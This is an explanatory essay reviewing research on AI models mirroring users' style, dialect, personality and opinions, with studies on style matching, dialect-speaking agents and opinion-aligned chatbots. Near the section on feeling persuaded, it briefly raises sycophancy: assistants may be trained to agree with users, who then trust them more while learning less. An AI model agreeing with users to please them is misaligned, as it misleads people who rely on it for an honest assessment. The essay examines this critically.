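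How much it matters who phrased a text depends on what the recipient uses it for. It makes little difference to a landlord reading a claim about the deposit, who can check it against the lease. It matters more to a friend judging whether the user means an apology, or to an employer who may be judging how well a job applicant writes.

Users can limit the distortion by doing more of the writing themselves. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI shifted readers' ratings by an average of 10.5 points when it worked only from the writer's level of agreement, and by about 5 or 6 when it reworked a full paragraph. Baumler and colleagues cite research in which AI reduced perceived authenticity least when people used it to explore early ideas rather than to produce the final text. For the apology, the assistant could ask the tenant what happened and what they regret, then leave them to write it.

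## Answering in the user's own style or dialect

An assistant drafting a letter for a tenant to sign has an obvious reason to write like the tenant. That reason doesn't apply when it answers the tenant's questions, so the case for mirroring the tenant's style there usually rests on how people talk to each other. People often shift towards a conversation partner's way of speaking, and tend to get on better when they do.

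### Moving towards a partner, or away

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles helped develop, explains why people adjust their language to the person they are talking to. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the motive as wanting to affiliate with the other person or to set oneself apart. A tenant who wants a favour might pick up the landlord's formal phrases, which the theory calls convergence. An example of divergence is a tenant who turns formal with a landlord who calls them "mate", to make clear that they aren't friends.

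A speaker can also match a listener's way of speaking more closely than the listener wants, which researchers call overaccommodation. For example, a teacher who borrows pupils' slang may use every word correctly and still annoy them, because they use the slang partly to sound different from teachers.

The theory therefore gives mirroring only limited support. Whether people welcome convergence depends on who is converging and what the style means to them.

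### Scoring a match between two messages

Language style matching measures how alike two speakers are in their use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. People choose these words mostly without thinking, and their frequency depends less on the topic than that of nouns or verbs does. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If a category of function word makes up a share f₁ of one text and f₂ of the other, the score for that category is:

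LSM = 1 − |f₁ − f₂| / (f₁ + f₂ + 0.0001)

The tiny number at the end prevents division by zero when neither text uses the category. The overall score is the average of the scores for eight categories.

Suppose the tenant writes, "Can I leave the flat and still keep my deposit?" and the assistant replies, "You can leave, but the landlord may keep your deposit." Each message has ten words, so each word makes up 10% of its message.

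| Category | Tenant | Assistant | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal pronouns | 20% (I, my) | 20% (you, your) | 1 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 10% (can) | 20% (can, may) | 0.67 |
| Articles | 10% (the) | 10% (the) | 1 |
| Conjunctions | 10% (and) | 10% (but) | 1 |
| Adverbs | 10% (still) | 0% | 0 |
| Prepositions | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Negations | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Impersonal pronouns | 0% | 0% | 1 |
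| **Average** | | | **0.83** |

Most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94, according to the makers of LIWC, the word-counting software that most researchers use for this. The assistant's reply just reaches that range. But if it said "landlords" instead of "the landlord", only the tenant would use an article, and the score would fall to 0.69. Three of the perfect scores come from words that neither of them used. This is why Durandard and colleagues warn against trusting scores for short messages.

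The formula also ignores spelling, capital letters, emoji and sentence length, which are the first things a reader would notice about "prob some of it yeah". It doesn't show who adapted to whom.

### How far models already copy

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open-weight models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations. The conversations came from collections of film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written by English learners. The researchers then compared each model's lines with the original speaker's lines at the same point, and with random lines from other conversations.

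The models usually copied the other speaker, often more than the original human had. In 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, they matched the length of the previous line significantly more closely than people did, and in 79% they reused more of its words. The results for function words were less consistent. Models copied them more than people did in 10% to 56% of cases, depending on the category.

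Blevins and colleagues think this comes from learning to predict text. Many documents have a single author, so continuing in the same style is usually a good prediction. Models trained further as assistants generally copied less, but they repeated names more often.

Some of the excess may come from how the researchers measured it. The largest Llama model without assistant training used quantifiers such as "some" less often than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one. Since only 27% of the human lines contained a quantifier, a reply without one usually counted as a match.

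Completing a film script is also unlike answering a user. In a later study, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages from a collection called WildChat. This study used a measure that separates the two sides of a conversation:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

For example, if 40% of all replies contained a negation, but 61% of replies to messages with a negation did, the score would be 0.21. This is ChatGPT's score for negations in English, while its users scored 0.08. ChatGPT averaged 0.068 across all the function words, and its users averaged 0.035. People talking to other people in two comparison collections scored between 0.020 and 0.036. So users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted about twice as much. ChatGPT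 also scored higher than its users, on average, in the other seven languages.

Durandard and colleagues also used WildChat but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In English conversations where every message had at least 20 words, they found average style matching of about 0.68, well below the human range. In another collection of chats, averages for 25 models ranged from 0.63 to 0.72.

The same team's second paper, *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* (2025), compared human and model answers to questions. The models' answers were closer to the questions in meaning, but the human answers were closer in style.

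### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that a model can adapt to its user's style and still write very differently from them. Suppose personal pronouns make up 12% of a chatty user's words, and an assistant that normally uses 4% increases its share to 6% for this user. The assistant has adapted, but its style matching score for pronouns is still only 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. The measure in Blevins's later study is designed to detect this change, and language style matching measures the gap that remains.

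The models also had different tasks. In the scripted dialogues, Blevins and colleagues told them to continue the conversation and cut them off after 40 tokens, so they couldn't produce the long, orderly answers people associate with AI assistants. When Durandard and colleagues asked models to continue extracts from novels, matching rose to around 0.8. A model seems to copy better when it continues a text than when it answers a question.

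Staying on topic can look like convergence too. ChatGPT's score for 100 common nouns in English was 0.442, compared with 0.141 for users. Blevins tried to limit the list to nouns with synonyms, so that each would represent a choice, but the list still includes words like "code" and "file" that are hard to avoid in an answer about programming. The convergence formula doesn't adjust for length either. Long messages contain more kinds of function word than short ones, so if they also get longer answers, the score will be positive even when the assistant hasn't adapted its style.

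The studies also disagree about whether matching increases during a conversation. Durandard and colleagues found a drop after the first exchange and no clear change after that, and Blevins found no consistent trend. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, report that 59% of 98 features converged more strongly over time in conversations with people from 75 countries. But they counted a feature as converging if its trend was larger than the trend for all features combined. Some features will always be above the average, so the 59% doesn't show that users and models became more alike overall. Like Blevins, they found that the models adapted to users more often than the reverse.

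The style a model copies may not be one the user would call their own. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages that people sent to human agents with those they sent to an AI assistant, and scored the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammatical fluency. An assistant that mirrors its user may therefore be copying a style the person uses only with AI.

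Copying a user's style also doesn't guarantee understanding. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played a game in which one player described pictures for the other to identify. Human pairs and AI pairs both gradually settled on shorter, more accurate descriptions, but mixed pairs did not. Prompting the model to write more like a human made its messages as short as people's, but mixed pairs still understood each other less well. Similarly, an assistant could copy a tenant's spelling of "depsit" and still have a different charge in mind.

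### A companion that adapted at every turn

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether people like it when a chatbot copies their style. They asked 162 American adults to chat for ten minutes about everyday topics with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

Half the participants used a chatbot with a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the other half, a program analysed the function words in the participant's last five messages before every reply and turned the result into a plain-English instruction for the chatbot. If someone seemed informal and sociable, for example, the instruction might be "be casual, friendly and social". Participants didn't know which version they had.

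Participants were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the fixed one, by 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a difference of that size, a random user of the fixed chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the adaptive one about 60% of the time. The researchers had expected the adaptive chatbot to do better. Participants also found it less personal and less human-like. The two chatbots did not differ significantly in trust, rapport, engagement or social presence (the sense of being with someone).

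Oddly, participants gave the fixed chatbot a higher average rating than the adaptive one for adapting to their way of talking (4.14 versus 3.74 on a five-point scale, d = 0.48).

The satisfaction result is suggestive but not conclusive. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.007, and the p-value for satisfaction was 0.009.

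The experiment also varied the chatbot's picture. Participants saw no picture, chose one of seven animals, or described an animal for an image generator to draw. Those who described an animal reported more rapport than those who chose one, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture.

### An unstable character or a poor copy?

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot seemed unstable because its tone could change from one reply to the next, so users might not have felt that they were talking to a consistent character. They call this a form of overaccommodation. This would explain why people noticed the adaptation but didn't recognise it as such.

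The evidence for it is thin. The researchers asked participants whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but they don't report the answers or how much its tone changed between replies. They present instability as a hypothesis for future experiments.

A simpler problem is that, in the chat logs, the adaptive chatbot wasn't much better than the fixed one at matching people's style. Average style matching didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Matching declined during conversations with the fixed chatbot and held up better with the adaptive one, but the difference was only about 0.006 per turn. If the averages were about equal, the fixed chatbot probably matched people slightly better at the start.

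Participants who said the fixed chatbot adapted to them may have been right, because Blevins's results show that a chatbot with no special instructions already adapts to its user. The experiment with the fixed chatbot therefore compared a model's ordinary mirroring with the same mirroring plus a changing instruction about tone.

The instructions were a crude way to match function words, since "casual, friendly and social" doesn't specify how many articles to use. Five chat messages may also contain only a few dozen words, and in the tenant's example above, dropping a single "the" cut the score from 0.83 to 0.69. Random variation in what someone typed could therefore have changed the chatbot's instructions even if their style stayed the same. In that case, poor measurement would have caused the instability, and both explanations would be partly right.

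Warmth could also matter. The fixed chatbot had instructions to be friendly to everyone, while the adaptive one's tone depended on the participant. Derner and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a blunt one for giving directions on a map, and neither was designed to mirror its users. People were more satisfied with the friendly one and found their destination more often, though those who got written directions and no chatbot did best. If Kagami answered terse users tersely, some of them may have missed the friendliness.

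Another experiment could separate these explanations by giving some users a chatbot that follows the sequence of style instructions generated for somebody else. Its tone would change just as often, but not in response to the user's own style. If people disliked it as much as the adaptive chatbot, the changes in tone would be the likely cause. Other users could get a chatbot that works out their style once and then keeps to it. If that also did badly, the problem would be the mirroring or the way the program described their style.

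### Earlier evidence for matching

Research on people gives designers some reason to expect mirroring to work. Durandard and colleagues cite studies in which co-workers with similar language styles liked each other more and couples with similar styles had more stable relationships. But people may match someone's style because they already like them, in which case making a chatbot match its user's style wouldn't make the user like it more.

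Some chatbot studies also favour alignment. Brandt and Wang cite research in which alignment made tasks feel less demanding and chatbots seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate, less involved way of talking. Chang and Wang cite a 2023 study of customers and animated agents by van Pinxteren and colleagues as evidence that style matching increases satisfaction.

The Kagami experiment doesn't refute these findings, because its adaptive version barely increased matching and its users had no task to complete. A customer who wants a refund may value an agent that gets to the point as quickly as they do, whereas someone chatting to a companion for ten minutes may care more about its character. The experiment does show that adding a mirroring system can make a chatbot seem less responsive.

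### An agent that speaks African American English or Queer slang

Copying a dialect raises different problems from copying someone's tone, because a dialect belongs to a community. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) examines African American English and Queer slang, a vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ people and especially with drag. Its participants were 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang.

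Each participant watched two short videos designed to test attention, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each video, they answered ten difficult questions, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered the beginning of an answer to each question, and participants chose whether to use its answer or work it out themselves. For one video the agent used standard American English, as in "Of course, I think it's…". For the other it used the participant's dialect, as in "Fa sho, I feel like it's…" or "Yasss queen! I would lean it's…". The researchers withheld the rest of each answer, so participants could judge the agent's answers only by their opening words.

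The main results cover the 399 and 406 participants who said the dialect agent was definitely using the dialect and the standard agent wasn't using it at all.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the agent's answer | Standard 72.0%, dialect 68.4% (d = 0.12) | Standard 71.2%, slang 68.7% (d = 0.08, not significant) |
| Trust | Higher for standard (d = 0.19) | No significant difference (d = 0.03) |
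| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (d = 0.20) | No significant difference (d = 0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower for standard (d = 0.22) | Lower for standard (d = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (d = 0.06) | Higher for slang (d = 0.23) |
| Overall preference | 70% preferred standard (d = 0.43) | 50% preferred standard (d = 0.01) |

The gap in reliance was small: on average, African American English speakers accepted about 0.3 more answers out of ten from the standard agent than from the one that used African American English. This doesn't mean that the standard agent served them better, because the study had no answers that could be right or wrong. They preferred the standard agent by a much clearer margin, although 30% still chose the other one.

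Queer slang speakers were evenly split. They felt more company with the slang-using agent but also found it more frustrating, which could both be true if the agent was entertaining but overused words like "diva". Basoah and colleagues found positive emotions in 32% of these participants' comments about it, but some participants complained that nobody talks like that constantly.

Participants in the experiment answered by clicking, so the agent had no writing of theirs to copy. It used a dialect that the researchers had chosen for the whole group, which is cruder than mirroring each person's writing. A real assistant could respond to how its user wrote.

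The quality of the imitation may also have affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated the standard phrases into African American English, and the researchers kept the translations that at least four out of five online raters associated with the dialect. The raters could be of any background, so a phrase might have been kept because outsiders associated it with the dialect. For the Queer slang, GPT-4 imitated celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul, but many people who use some Queer slang don't talk that way, especially about ordinary things such as the colour of a watch.

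### What Black Americans said they wanted

Sandoval and colleagues studied both how good the imitation is and whether people want it. In one part of the study, 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and social media posts, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each continuation. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

For the interviews, GPT-4o mini's text scored 1.18 on whether it contained features of African American English, while the real speakers' words scored 0.18. The model's text also scored higher for sounding like something a Black American would say, at 1.01 compared with 0.39. The model seems to have overdone the dialect, much as the blog imitations showed more of a writer's traits than the writer's own posts did.

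On average, the raters didn't find the models' interview text mocking and didn't think they would be offended if a chatbot said it, though some objected strongly to particular examples. One model, Llama 3, scored slightly above zero for mockery when it continued social media posts, while the real posts scored −0.79.

The raters were more favorable than many of Basoah and colleagues' participants. This may be because the raters read text that continued a person's words, whereas the participants knew that an AI agent was addressing them. People may accept a sentence as authentic but still not want an AI to say it to them.

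The survey of 104 Black Americans covered that choice directly for customer service, email, personal and professional assistants, an online course and text messages. Besides automatic detection or a switch, respondents could choose standard English every time or African American English every time, or say they had no preference.

Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Respondents leaned towards standard English in formal settings and were more open to African American English in casual ones. Standard English was the most popular choice for completing emails, while automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than for other uses. That makes sense, because in a text message the software is writing as the user, often to people who speak the same way.

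The survey asked about imaginary situations, and people who ask for a switch might never use it. But the wish for control is informative, because many respondents chose the switch when they could have asked for an assistant that always used African American English or detected their dialect automatically.

### Speaking a dialect without wanting it from a machine

People often use a dialect to show that they belong to a community. Basoah and colleagues suggest that an AI agent can't claim to belong, so when it uses African American English it seems to be taking an identity that isn't its own. In terms of accommodation theory, a dialect can help a community distinguish itself from outsiders, and an outsider who converges on it weakens that distinction. One participant particularly objected to the idea that someone who wasn't Black might have programmed the agent.

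Sandoval and colleagues cite research on people who aren't Black imitating or mocking African American English on social media. A reader who has seen a lot of this imitation or mockery has good reason to be suspicious of a company's chatbot that says "fa sho".

Many speakers also choose whom they use their dialect with. They may use it with family and friends but switch to standard English at work, where using dialect has exposed people to discrimination. An assistant that replies in a user's dialect may therefore treat the conversation as more intimate than the user intended. For example, a tenant who writes "she late" about a letting agent may only be describing what happened, without inviting a reply in dialect.

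Queer slang may have provoked less resistance because people learn it differently. Basoah and colleagues point out that many African American English speakers grow up with the dialect at home, but most Queer people pick up the slang later. The two experiments can't test this explanation, though, because the slang phrases were also more playful than the African American English ones.

### Why a standard default isn't neutral

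Answering everyone in standard English would be the simplest response to these findings and would match what most of the African American English speakers preferred, but that preference deserves scrutiny. Participants often said the standard English agent was easier to understand or more professional, and one said the other agent sounded as if it couldn't speak "proper English". Basoah and colleagues connect such comments to a wider habit of treating standard English as a sign of competence.

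This resembles the adaptive preferences described earlier, where people come to want what their circumstances have led them to expect. Someone who has learned over years that speaking African American English makes people take them less seriously might reasonably not want it from a source they need to trust. Giving them standard English respects their choice but does nothing about the prejudice behind it. Overriding the choice would be worse, since they would have to put up with an unwanted imitation to change other people's attitudes.

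Standard English is also a dialect. People who grew up with it get an assistant that already writes the way they do, while others have to adapt more. Sandoval and colleagues cite research on the effort that African American English speakers make to be understood by language technology. In one study they cite, speech recognition systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

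An assistant can reduce that burden without replying in African American English. It needs to understand "she late" as a complete sentence and answer the question without correcting the grammar, and it shouldn't give a worse answer because of how someone asked.

An assistant that wrote only in standard English would still not serve the 30% who preferred the agent that used African American English. Automatic detection wouldn't reliably find them, because someone who habitually switches to standard English with machines could still want replies in African American English.

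## When the assistant shares the user's personality or opinions

An assistant can also share its user's personality or opinions, whatever wording it uses. The usual argument for designing it that way is that people like others who resemble them. Much of the everyday evidence, such as how alike friends and couples tend to be, doesn't show that similarity makes people like each other.

### Why similar people end up together

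In sociology, homophily is the tendency of similar people to have more contact with each other than dissimilar people do. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and many other relationships. In one study it cites, 88% of third graders' friendships were with children in their own grade.

An eight-year-old may like other eight-year-olds best, but school also puts them in a room together all day. McPherson and colleagues use "baseline homophily" for the similarity that would arise if people formed ties at random with whoever was available, and "inbreeding homophily" for any similarity above that. They warn against reading inbreeding homophily as a preference for similar people, because neighbourhoods, workplaces and clubs also bring similar people together.

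Suppose half the adults in a town are extraverts, but extraverts make up 80% of the people in its bars. If everyone in the bars makes friends with whoever is standing next to them, 80% of the friends they make will be extraverts, even though nobody preferred extraverts.

Choice also helps explain why friends are alike. Studies that followed teenagers over time found that they had mostly picked friends who already behaved as they did, whereas researchers had once attributed the resemblance to peer pressure. But these studies don't settle how much of that choice came from preference and how much from opportunity, meaning who the teenagers happened to meet. Users don't meet an assistant through a shared school or social circle, so opportunity can't explain why they would like it. An argument for mirroring therefore needs evidence that similarity itself makes people like someone.

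### Actual and perceived similarity

In the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne showed people an attitude questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly completed. The researchers had filled it in themselves, varying how much it agreed with the participant's own views. People liked the stranger more when more of the answers matched their own, a finding that became known as the similarity-attraction effect. Opportunity couldn't explain the result, because the researchers decided how similar the stranger would seem.

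*A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) used 240 laboratory studies to compare two explanations for why people like those who are similar to them. Byrne thought that agreement is rewarding, so people come to like whoever agrees with them. The alternative is that people treat similarity as information. If someone shares my views and I think my views are sensible, I have reason to think well of them. An assistant could provide the reward as a person could. But if a developer has instructed it to agree with everyone, its agreement carries no information about how sensible it is.

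Actual similarity is how closely two people match on some measure, such as a personality questionnaire, and perceived similarity is how alike they feel they are. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction*, combined 313 studies and found that attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity.

Those averages combine settings with very different results. Actual similarity mattered most when people only read about someone they never met. Its effect shrank after even a short interaction and was no longer significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings. PsyPost's *Similarity in long-term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* likewise reports that similarity between partners had only a modest and inconsistent link with better outcomes.

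Perceived similarity is harder to interpret because it may result from liking someone. McPherson and colleagues point out that people tend to assume their friends agree with them, partly because friends avoid subjects they disagree on. A user who enjoys talking to an assistant might likewise assume it is similar to them.

Developers can control only actual similarity, by matching the assistant's instructions to what they know about the user. Chatbot experiments usually last a few minutes, so they resemble the human studies in which actual similarity still had some effect. Those studies give little reason to expect the effect to last through months of use.

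### Computers with personalities

The claim that similarity-attraction applies to computers goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher who argued that people treat computers as social actors. In experiments published in the 1990s and early 2000s, he and his colleagues gave computers simple personalities through scripted text or synthetic speech. Participants were more attracted to a computer whose dominant or submissive language matched their own personality, and extraverts preferred an extraverted voice.

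Later results were mixed. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) cites a study in which customers were more engaged with a service agent whose level of extraversion matched theirs, and one by Isbister and Nass in which people preferred a character with a complementary personality. It also cites a more recent test of a text-based health assistant, in which matching had no significant benefit.

These systems mostly followed scripts, so researchers usually compared only the extremes of a single trait. With a language model, they can describe a whole personality in a prompt and let the user lead the conversation.

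### A mirror and its inverse

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, each with 100 people. Every participant chatted with two versions of an OpenAI model, named Pat and Alex, and then rated both. Participants knew they were talking to AI. In all three experiments, the researchers told the model to write like a person chatting with a friend.

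Participants rated how far they agreed with six statements: that they and the chatbot were similar, that they had enjoyed the conversation, that they would chat again, that the chatbot had understood them, that it felt different from them and that it felt distant. The researchers reversed the last two scores and averaged all six to get an affiliation score from −2 to +2.

In the main experiment, participants first completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). The researchers put each score on a scale from −2 to +2. They used the five scores, *m*, to instruct the mirror persona, and reversed every sign for the inverse persona, *i*:

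i = −m

Someone with scores of (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) would therefore also talk to a chatbot with scores of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). Someone whose five scores were all zero would talk to two chatbots with identical personalities.

Participants sent 24 messages to each persona. They affiliated more with the mirror. The effect size was 0.57, meaning the average gap between their two ratings was 0.57 times the standard deviation of those gaps. Sixty-four percent of participants gave the mirror a higher score. The preference was stronger among people whose mirror and inverse differed more, as the researchers had predicted when they registered the experiment in advance.

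Two of the six statements are directly about similarity and difference. If a chatbot imitates someone's personality well, that person should find it more similar to themselves, so part of the effect only shows that the imitation worked. But Castiello and colleagues report that people were also more willing to chat again with the chatbot that mirrored them, which is closer to a measure of liking.

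### Similar or simply nicer

The way the researchers built the inverse persona causes a bigger problem. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind, reliable and calm, so an inverse persona will usually be unkind, unreliable and anxious. Rahman and Desai also measured the Big Five, using a shorter questionnaire with 150 American adults. Their averages, converted to the same scale, show what the two personas would look like for a typical person:

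| Trait | Mirror | Inverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Extraversion | −0.37 | +0.37 |
| Agreeableness | +1.02 | −1.02 |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | +0.48 |

Most people would probably rather chat with the mirror persona in this table, even if they don't resemble it. The messages in the experiment fit this explanation, since the mirror personas wrote many more positive messages than the inverse ones, by one standard deviation, and fewer negative ones.

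The results for individual traits help to separate similarity from niceness. The more agreeable people were, the more they preferred the chatbot that mirrored their personality. That would happen if everyone liked the more agreeable chatbot, but if people only wanted similarity, disagreeable people should have preferred their mirrors just as strongly. More neurotic people were slightly keener on their neurotic mirrors, which doesn't fit the niceness explanation, but that result wasn't significant.

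Another experiment could settle this by having each participant chat with an assistant that mirrors them and with one that mirrors someone else. The two would be equally pleasant on average, but only the first would resemble the participant.

The researchers also have ties to OneReach.ai, a company that sells conversational AI. Two of them held fellowships it funded, and a third is its scientific advisor. In *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the team says the fellowship was the catalyst for the project and provided the platform they used. They also say the funders had no role in the design or analysis, and they declare no competing interests. A company selling chatbots that developers can tailor would benefit from evidence that people like tailored ones, so replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

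### Anxious users and an anxious chatbot

An earlier experiment by the same team shows more clearly what happens when the shared trait is unpleasant. One version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. The prompts included answers to an anxiety questionnaire, such as "I almost always feel nervous and restless". The researchers compared the ratings of 89 participants with each person's own anxiety.

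The more anxious people were, the more they affiliated with the anxious chatbot (a correlation of 0.30). Anxiety was not significantly related to how people rated the calm chatbot.

The correlation compares anxious people with calmer people, not one chatbot with the other, so it doesn't show that anxious users prefer an anxious assistant. An anxious person could rate the anxious chatbot higher than other people did and still like the calm one better. On average, participants clearly preferred the calm chatbot, rating it 0.61 against −0.20 for the anxious one.

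Participants also sent more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one, and the difference was larger for more anxious people. The researchers suggest that a shared misfortune can create a sense of connection. But if the tenant is lying awake over the deposit, an assistant that worries too might feel like good company and still make the tenant more anxious. The experiment measured how connected people felt after chats of up to ten minutes, not how anxious they were afterwards.

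### A thousand short debates

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) compared shared personality with shared opinions in one experiment. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK and measured their extraversion and their views on one of five questions, such as whether the rich should pay more tax. Each person then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes.

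In a two-by-two design, the researchers randomly instructed the assistant to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal. Each participant used one of the four versions, so some had an assistant that shared both their personality and their opinion, while others had one that shared only one or neither.

People rated an assistant that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm, persuasive and satisfying to use. Sharing their personality did not help and, if anything, slightly lowered the ratings. The standardized effects of shared opinions were 0.19 for competence, 0.22 for trust and 0.16 for satisfaction, while those of shared personality were −0.06, −0.07 and −0.05.

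The results are easier to picture as ratings. This table uses the researchers' regression coefficients to calculate average trust, out of 5, for people one point from neutral on the opinion or extraversion scale:

| Participant | Trust in a matching assistant | Trust in an opposite assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour of the proposal | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Against the proposal | 3.67 | 3.08 |
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
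| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |

On average, people trusted an assistant about half a point more when it shared their opinion than when it opposed it. Introverts trusted the extraverted assistant more than the introverted one, while extraverts trusted the introverted one slightly more. These differences were modest. Participants' opinions and the assistant's stance together explained only about 5% of the variation in trust, and participants' and the assistant's personalities explained about 1%.

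Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with an introverted assistant and were glad when an extraverted one took the lead. They also point out that people may simply be used to chatbots that behave like extraverts.

The comparison between opinion and personality wasn't entirely even, because the participants had come to discuss their opinions. The assistant's disagreement about taxes was obvious, but its introversion showed only in its manner. If they had asked it to fix a spreadsheet, there might have been nothing to disagree about. Agreement also tends to come with encouragement. In a sample conversation the researchers published, the agreeing assistant opens its replies with phrases such as "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!". People may have liked the encouragement as well as the shared opinion.

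### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

Participants reported their opinions again after the conversation. They had rated agreeing assistants as more persuasive, but disagreeing assistants seemed to change their opinions more. The regression coefficients give these averages for people who started one point on either side of neutral:

| Opinion before | After an agreeing assistant | After a disagreeing assistant |
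| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1.00 | +0.68 |
| −1 | −1.11 | −0.62 |

An assistant that agreed with users did not change the views of a proposal's supporters, but it moved opponents 0.11 points further against the proposal. An assistant that disagreed with users moved them 0.32 to 0.38 points towards the other side.

Measurement error may explain some of this gap. A person's score on a short questionnaire depends partly on chance, so people with high or low scores tend to score closer to the middle the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. This drift would have looked like persuasion when the assistant disagreed with the user, and would have hidden some persuasion when it agreed. A group that answered the questions twice without a conversation would have shown how large the drift was.

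The comparison across each row is safer, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. Among people who started at +1, those given a disagreeing assistant ended up 0.32 points lower than those given an agreeing one. Among people who started at −1, those given a disagreeing assistant ended up 0.49 points higher. So the assistant's position affected people's opinions, but their ratings of its persuasiveness reflected that effect poorly.

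The distinction would matter to a tenant who wrongly believes the landlord owes them the whole deposit. They may trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, but they need one that changes their mind. (Whether training encourages assistants to agree anyway is the problem of sycophancy.) The experiment can't show which assistant served its participants better, because researchers can't check whether space exploration is worth the money.

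### Why the personality results differ

Castiello and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot with their own personality, while Eder and colleagues found no such preference. One difference is that Castiello's chatbot copied all five of the user's personality traits, while Eder's GPT-5 assistant varied only in extraversion. Agreeableness probably affects how pleasant a chatbot is more than extraversion does, and only Castiello's experiment varied it on purpose.

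That can't be the whole explanation, because Castiello and colleagues also tested extraversion alone and found that more extraverted people affiliated more with an extraverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28 among 97 participants). Eder and colleagues, however, found that extraverts and introverts rated the extraverted assistant about equally.

The two teams do agree that introverts did not rate the introverted version higher than extraverts did. In the smaller experiment, people's extraversion made almost no difference to how they rated it (a correlation of 0.02), and in the larger one, introverts rated it lower than extraverts did. This is strong evidence against giving users a quiet assistant just because they are quiet themselves, at least if the aim is to be liked in a first conversation.

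The studies' designs may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Castiello and colleagues had each person talk to two opposite personas and rate both at the end, which made the contrast easy to notice. They also told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which gave them a reason to think about its personality. Participants in the debates met only one assistant, as most users do, and had nothing to compare it with.

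Comparing two ratings from the same person also changes the meaning of an effect size. The 0.57 in the mirror experiment is in units of the gap between a person's two ratings, and those gaps can vary much less than the ratings themselves. Suppose the ratings have the same spread for both chatbots. If a person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the same preference would be only

0.57 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.36

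standard deviations of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, it would stay at 0.57. Readers should therefore be careful about setting this figure beside effect sizes from experiments where each person used one chatbot.

The tasks also differed. In a friendly chat, much of the enjoyment comes from the other party's personality. In a five-minute debate, people may care more about whether the assistant has a good argument, and the introverted version may have seemed to have little to say. The teams also asked different questions, which suited their tasks. One asked about connection, and the other mostly about competence, trust and satisfaction. An extravert might feel close to a bubbly chatbot without trusting it more.

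On extraversion, the larger experiment deserves more weight because it had about ten times as many participants and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Castiello and colleagues did that only for their mirror experiment. The evidence for matching the user's whole personality comes from that mirror experiment, which can't separate the effect of a chatbot being similar to the user from the effect of it being nicer.

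### The case for a moderate personality

If matching individual users brings little benefit, a designer could look for one personality that suits nearly everyone. Rahman and Desai compared three personalities for GPT-4o, each with 50 people, who had up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with it. They set all five traits to low in one personality, medium in another and high in the third, treating emotional stability as the opposite of neuroticism.

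Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* shows how each persona answered a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. The low version suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art and asked whether either appealed to the user. The medium version suggested the same two activities and briefly described them. The high version called Manhattan "a cultural playground" and added "How exciting!"

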